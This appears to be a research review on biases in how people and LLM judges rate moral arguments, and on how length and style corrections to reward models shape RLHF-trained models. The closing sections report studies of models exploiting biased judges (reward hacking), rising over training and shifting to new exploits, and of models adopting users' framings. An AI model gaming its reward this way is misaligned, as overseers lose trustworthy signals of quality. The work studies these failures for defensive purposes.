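The clearest evidence comes from syllogisms, which have almost no style to remove. For example, someone might argue that all dogs are animals and some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would still be true if all pets were cats. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a classic experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people called invalid syllogisms valid about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

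Language models vary much more. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models judged syllogisms more accurately when the logically correct verdict matched intuition. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points, but it was 46.9 for a small Llama model and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A strong LLM judge may therefore resist this appeal better than most people do, at least in short formal arguments about facts. Moral arguments in ordinary prose leave more premises unstated, so a judge has more gaps to fill with its own opinions.

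People show the same tendency outside logic problems. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites a series of studies in which people thought everyday arguments were better when they agreed with the claim. In the experiment in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people shifted their criterion, as the judges in JUPE did, and were more willing to believe statements that suited their politics, whether or not the statements were true.

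Recruiting thoughtful raters is unlikely to remove bias towards their own side. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, open-minded thinking predicts resistance to most cognitive biases, but study after study has found that it has a negligible relationship with this one.

Agreement with the conclusion isn't always an irrelevant influence. If a conclusion seems clearly wrong and really does follow from the premises, a rater has a reason to doubt one of the premises, and moral philosophers often argue in exactly this way. But disliking a conclusion is no reason to think that the premises fail to support it. Researchers can test for that error by giving raters a twin argument, with the same structure and the opposite conclusion. In the careful hospital argument, patients have a right not to be deceived and silence about an error is usually deception, so hospitals should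 usually disclose harmless errors. Its twin could be:

> Patients have a right not to be worried needlessly. Telling a patient about a harmless error usually worries them needlessly. So hospitals should usually keep quiet about harmless errors.

Raters can reasonably find one set of premises more plausible than the other, but they should give the two inferences the same score. If supporters of disclosure rate the first inference higher and opponents rate the second higher, both groups are scoring the conclusion instead of the inference.

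### Vivid cases and comparisons

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared philosophical arguments for giving to charity with a story about a child whom donations had helped. Schwitzgebel says in Nautilus that moving stories about rescued children significantly raised donations in the team's experiments, but that the team's philosophical arguments never did.

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find an argument that would persuade people to donate to charity. The rules barred stories, real people and vivid descriptions, so the 90 entries already had something like a neutral register (Schwitzgebel, 2024, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?*). *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* (Brodie, Nemirow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with these entries. In the first, people who read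 one of five promising entries gave away about $1 more of a possible $10 bonus than people who read a control text. In the second, nearly 9,000 people each read one of the 90 entries. Arguments did better when they mentioned children, described the specific impact of a donation, or emphasised that a small cost could bring a large benefit.

Even with vivid description banned, arguments that mentioned children raised an average of $3.76, against $3.26 for the rest. The mention of children may not account for the whole difference, because contestants chose what to put in their entries and arguments with one effective feature often had others. Donations are also a poor guide to an argument's soundness. If $5 buys a mosquito net that could save a life, giving more after learning this is a sensible response to a relevant premise.

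The choice of comparison raises a similar problem. The most successful entry compared children in distant countries with a child drowning in a shallow pond nearby. Schwitzgebel predicted that arguments would do well if they began with the reader's reaction to someone close and then pointed out that distant people are similar. A graduate student found six entries of this kind, which raised an average of $3.85, compared with $3.38 for the others. This is weak evidence because there were only six, including the most successful entry, which also had eight of the ten features most strongly associated with donations.

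A neutral rewrite can't remove a comparison like this, because the comparison is the argument's inference. Silence about a harmless error can be compared to a pharmacist hiding a mistaken dose, which makes disclosure seem obligatory, or to a waiter who drops a fork in the kitchen and fetches a clean one without saying so, which makes disclosure seem fussy. Both comparisons can be put in equally plain words. Which is better depends on whether the late tablet is more like the dose or the fork, and a rater who sees only one comparison may never consider that question. Showing different raters the same argument with different comparisons would reveal how much the verdict depends on the comparison.

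Emotion that comes from the facts of a case is not necessarily a fault. Rewriting can tone down emotional language, which had effects in both directions in the experiment described earlier, but some facts are upsetting however they are worded. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) asked people to rate how well the context justified an argument's emotional appeal, using 1,176 pairs of arguments and contexts. The overall ratings were most closely associated with whether the appeal was in proportion to the evidence and whether it was socially acceptable. People did not necessarily judge stronger appeals to be less justified.

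These ratings are still people's opinions, and a person moved by an appeal may be more inclined to call it justified. Language models can't yet replace human raters for this judgment. Chen and Eger tested two, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones.

### Omitted objections

A neutral rewrite must not add an objection that the author left out, since that would change the argument. Authors who ignore objections may therefore still get higher ratings. The review *Biases in bioethics* notes that people may think one-sided arguments are better than balanced ones, even when they disagree with the conclusion.

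The donation experiment adds little support. The 19 entries that addressed counterarguments raised $3.29 on average, and the others raised $3.45. With 20 features tested and no correction for multiple comparisons, this difference (p = .048) could easily be due to chance. In the persuasion research that O'Keefe reviewed, however, messages that mentioned an objection without refuting it were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored it. An author who knows of a good objection but can't answer it would then be more persuasive leaving it out, even though readers need it to judge the argument.

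Researchers could estimate how much leaving out an objection raises an argument's rating by showing raters the objection after their first rating and asking them to rate the argument again. For the hospital argument, the objection might be that patients who hear about every late tablet will stop paying attention when something serious goes wrong. Another group should see a weak objection, such as that disclosure uses paper, as a control like the trivial blemish in the two-by-two test. Subtracting this group's drop in rating from the first group's would give a fairer estimate than the first group's drop alone.

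### Mature-sounding moral vocabulary

Words such as "dignity", "autonomy" and "universal rights" can make a moral argument sound thoughtful. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this language in more than 600 responses by 13 language models to six well-known dilemmas. LLM judges sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest in the lowest stages, social expectations and rules in the middle ones, and abstract principles in the highest two. The judges placed 86% of the responses in the highest two stages. For people, typically about 20% fall in those two stages and 50% in the fourth.

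Some models justified their choices in the language of Kohlberg's highest stages of moral development but chose actions that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of the third or fourth stage. The researchers call this "moral decoupling" and found the largest gaps in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, though reasoning and action were broadly aligned in most models. The measure is questionable because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and two people at the same stage can choose opposite actions. A mismatch in stage is therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than arguing for one action and then choosing the other.

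Style may be affecting the stage ratings. Across the models, higher stages correlated with greater semantic density (r = 0.61) and more complex syntax (r = 0.55). These correlations don't show that style raised the ratings, and when Li and colleagues made the syntax of papers more complex, review scores barely changed. Kasat and colleagues did not check the stages against human ratings. They also acknowledge a possible circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the language that developers train models to produce.

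Moral-sounding language can also become more common without any deeper commitment to a moral theory. In the training experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the model argued from five ethical frameworks, and its style changed in much the same way under all of them. When it argued as a Kantian, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

Raters seem likely to mistake elevated vocabulary for sound reasoning, but none of this shows that they do. Neutral rewriting would often leave such vocabulary alone, because a word like "dignity" may be the only statement of a premise. One way to find out whether it states one is to ask what the word adds to the argument. "Respect for dignity requires disclosure" might mean that patients are entitled to decide for themselves which errors matter. Someone could then dispute that premise by pointing to patients who would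 rather leave the matter to their doctors. If nobody can say what "dignity" means in the argument, the word is probably there for its sound. But replacing it with a specific premise may say more than the author did, so that version should be tested separately from the neutral rewrite.

Kasat and colleagues suggest testing language models on pairs of dilemmas in which the response with the most impressive moral language conflicts with the correct action. The same idea would work for raters. A study could put the argument with the planted flaw in high-minded vocabulary and the sound one in plain words, then record which the raters prefer.

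## What happens when controlled ratings are used to train models

A bias that hardly matters on a leaderboard can matter a great deal when developers use the ratings to train models. A leaderboard such as Arena scores existing answers, so an uncorrected preference for expressive writing only moves some models up or down a few places. During training, the model writes several answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well, so its answers shift towards whatever biases the control left in the scores.

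A common form of training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, each possible answer has

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a reward model scores a florid argument 0.2 points above an equally sound plain one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the florid argument would win only 55% of comparisons. But if β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of writing the florid one by e² ≈ 7.4. A model that used to write the two equally often would now write the florid one 88% of the time. Real training usually stops before the optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

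### How a length penalty can produce overconfidence

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model, subtracting a fixed amount from the score for every token. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
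| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 = not at all) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues call the model's shift from one rewarded feature to another "reward bias substitution". Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. Trivia accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning. In a moral argument, the same pressure could remove a qualification such as "usually".

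Testing the reward model on a fixed set of texts could not have predicted this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can tell a successful correction from a substitution or an over-correction, even if the testers know the true quality of every text. In their example, a reward model adds together length, confidence and quality, and a correction removes length. Training with the corrected scores instead of the original ones then makes these differences:

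change in average confidence = −cov(length, confidence)/β

change in average quality = −cov(length, quality)/β

The covariances describe the starting model's answers. If its longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length makes the model more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward lowers quality. Two developers could apply the same correction to the same reward model, see the same benchmark scores, and get opposite results because they started from different models.

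Papers on correcting biases in training from ratings rarely report enough evidence to show whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 such papers, and none reported both how quality changed after training and how the features the correction didn't target changed.

### Three ways to correct the reward

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of score against length, where each point depends mainly on answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. If answers of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and answers of about 2,000 average 2.6, the correction lowers the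 longer answers' scores by 0.6 points relative to the shorter ones.

Subtracting a curve that estimates the effect of length on scores raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 percentage points on RewardBench, a test that pairs better answers with worse ones. Applying the method to markdown instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points. However, subtracting the curve also removes any credit that longer answers earn for explanations and supporting evidence, which people often value, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. Where that is likely, Huang and colleagues' method lets developers subtract only part of the curve.

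Lamparth and colleagues found another problem when they retested the method on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of chat questions. But training usually compares answers to the same question, and within each question the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the one before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before.

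Length should count in some cases, for example when a user asks for 150 words or fewer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore has the narrower goal of stopping reward models from preferring an incorrect answer just because it is more verbose. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train the reward model to treat length as something the user may request. They first showed that six reward models relied little on the question. The models picked the answer that people preferred 56–64% of the time, and did about as well (58–65%) after the researchers replaced every question with "empty prompt".

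Their extra training pairs keep the answer fixed and change the question. Suppose people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. The reward model then learns two things:

- The 200-word answer should score higher under the original question than under the same question with a 150-word limit.
- The 120-word answer should score higher with the limit than without it.

The probability that answer *y* fits question *q* better than question *q′* is sigmoid(r(*q*, *y*) − r(*q′*, *y*)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a pair of questions. Both sides contain the same answer, so its length can't explain the preference unless the model also takes the question into account. On test pairs balanced for length, accuracy rose from 54–61% to 70–73%. Reward models trained with only one of the two kinds of pair did little or no better than the uncorrected ones.

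In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) retrained a reward model on rewritten answers to reduce its length bias. They took 50,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini write variants, some with the same content at a different length and others with different content at the same length. They classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of the changes in length reversed the reward model's choice, which happened in 47% of pairs. In those pairs, they trained the model to prefer the shorter answer to a shortened version of the longer one. They also trained it to prefer an original answer to a version of the same length with worse content.

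This depends on the rewriting model changing length without changing content. If it shortened the careful hospital argument by cutting the premise that silence is usually deception, the reward model would treat the damaged argument as equivalent to the original. The retraining also seems to have removed a bias toward longer answers without adding much ability to tell which answer is better. In human comparisons where the preferred answer was much shorter, the reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, about the same as guessing.

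All three teams trained chatbots with their corrected rewards and tested them on AlpacaEval's general instructions.

| Correction | Model trained | Win rate, uncorrected → corrected | Change in average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a length curve (Huang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 41.8% → 51.4% | −22% |
| Conditioning on length requests (Cai and colleagues) | Qwen2-1.5B | 40.3% → 49.3% | −54% |
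| Counterfactual pairs (Kim and colleagues) | OpenLLaMA-3B | 19.0% → 37.2% | −45% |

The models faced different opponents, so the rows don't show which correction is best. The gains are large, but a plain penalty on every character also raised Llama-3-8B to 50.0%, so the fitted curve added little in that case. None of the three studies tested moral arguments. A chatbot can also win more of these comparisons without getting better at telling good inferences from bad ones.

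### A model trained on its own moral arguments

The most direct evidence on moral arguments comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, whose model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and judged them in pairs. They converted the verdicts into a strength *s* for each argument and then subtracted a length penalty:

r = s − λ × (length − group average) / (group standard deviation), with λ = 0.30

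Training made an argument more likely if its *r* was above the average of the other seven. The judge was also instructed not to let length or style influence it beyond what each dimension of quality required. Even so, before the penalty, an argument one standard deviation longer than its group's average had an advantage 0.30 standard deviations higher. The penalty reduced this to −0.04, so it worked almost exactly as intended within each group. The average answer still grew from 780 words to 1,078.

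The formula doesn't penalize an increase in length that the whole group shares. Suppose three arguments have 700, 800 and 900 words. The penalty subtracts about 0.37 from the longest argument's score, adds the same amount to the shortest's and leaves the middle one's unchanged. If all three grow by 300 words, so does the group average, and the adjustments stay the same.

That explains why the penalty didn't stop the growth, but something else must have started it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the wording the judge rewarded tended to appear in longer answers. The model also wrote out its thinking before each answer, but training acted directly only on the answer, so all the pressure fell there. The thinking shrank from 392 words to 265 as the answers grew. The training algorithm may also slightly favour long answers.

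The longer answers account for most, but not all, of the rise in "must" and "should" described earlier, so a perfect length control would not have fully prevented it. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more common, which suggests that the model gave more instructions without simply becoming dogmatic.

Checking the judge only on human arguments would have pointed to the wrong problem. Its overall verdicts on those were closest to its verdicts on rhetoric, but on the model's own arguments they correlated most with its verdicts on dialectic (0.94) and least with those on rhetoric (0.53).

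The next table compares the model before and after training. The last column shows the untrained model when its prompt includes four examples of good responses chosen to discourage these faults.

| Outcome | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
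| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sides with the person telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test |

Training made the model more direct and consistent but did not improve its judgment. The examples in the prompt made it even more consistent but also much more likely to accept the user's framing, so measuring consistency is a poor substitute for testing judgment.

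The framing result is less certain than the others because the model scored its own replies. A larger model from the same family flagged the problem in far more of them, 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose by both measures, but the figures differ too much for either to be a reliable estimate of how common it is. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the question. If they are right, a user who asks "Since silence is deception, must the hospital tell me?" would get a firm answer that rests on the disputed premise.

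The gain in consistency didn't extend to the model's judging either. When it compared human arguments, the share of verdicts that changed with their order rose from 29.9% to 38.5%.

The general pattern held in two further runs that each changed one part of the design. One trained the model's thinking as well as its answers, and the other used invented dilemmas instead of dilemmas from novels. Both runs kept nearly all of the gain in consistency and showed a similar rise in "must" and "should", but they sided with the storyteller more often than the main run did, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. Training the thinking recovered 2.1 points of accuracy on fables but raised acceptance of the user's framing by 5.8 points.

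De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that they trained one small model, once per configuration, so their confidence intervals don't cover the differences that a repeat run might produce. They also note that the main dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century Western novels, and that no person rated the model's arguments. The model always judged its own arguments, so the change in style may only occur with self-judging. The drop in accuracy on fables is probably real for this model (95% interval −4.8 to −1.5 points), but larger models or a separate judge could give different results.

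### What to check during training

Developers should track many style features in the model's writing throughout training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For moral arguments, it would make sense to add hedges, boosters, words of obligation and the number of objections answered. If one of these rises, developers should read the arguments to see why, since more hedges, for example, may mean more careful claims.

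Controlling only for headings and lists is not enough, because models can also exploit a judge's bias towards certain words, a certain tone or self-praise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberately biased judges. Once a model began to exploit a bias, the rate at which it did so usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 training steps. A bias towards a particular format was harder to exploit than the other biases, apparently because the small model could produce the format only 66% of the time. A model that already formats well would not have that difficulty, and even a little biased data can teach a reward model to prefer lists.

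No list of features to control for will be complete. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model to correct the exploits they had found, but the next model trained with it used mostly different exploits. Its reward kept rising while its score on a separate test rose and then fell. The researchers therefore prefer to look for new exploits throughout training and penalise each one as it appears.

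Length penalties should use a reference length that doesn't change as the model trains. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) compares each reply with the length of a real human reply and applies no penalty within a tolerance band. Outside the band, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess or shortfall, up to a cap, and is steeper for replies that are too short. If De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had used a band of 20% either side of the original 780 words, the average answer would have exceeded the upper limit of 936 words by the end of training. A separate reference for each dilemma would be better than a single figure, because some dilemmas need more premises than others.

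A fixed reference alone doesn't prevent over-correction if the training algorithm still compares scores within a group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows how a length penalty can discourage good answers when nearly all answers are good. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct and earn one point each, while the other earns none. The average is 0.9375, so a correct answer is only 0.0625 points above it. If its length penalty is 0.1 points more than the group's average penalty, it falls below the average and training makes it less likely. In a group of sound moral arguments, training could likewise discourage one that is longer because it answers an objection, so the penalty should be small compared with how far a good answer typically scores above the average.

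*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits drift without a length target. It splits the reward into several dimensions, rescales them so that none can dominate, and adjusts the weight of any dimension whose influence grows beyond its initial share. Answers stayed near 1,600 tokens, while comparable methods produced answers of 2,400 to 3,300 tokens. The method could also limit the influence of features that nobody thought to measure, although the reported evidence is about length.

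Finally, developers need tests of judgment that are kept out of training and don't rely on the judge used in training. For moral arguments, these could include arguments with planted flaws, matched arguments with opposite conclusions, and questions that contain a false premise. Developers should also test whether reordering the options changes the model's answers, but score this separately so that a gain in consistency can't hide a loss of accuracy. They should train models with and without the control, several times each, and run the same tests on all of them, because a single pair of runs can differ by chance.
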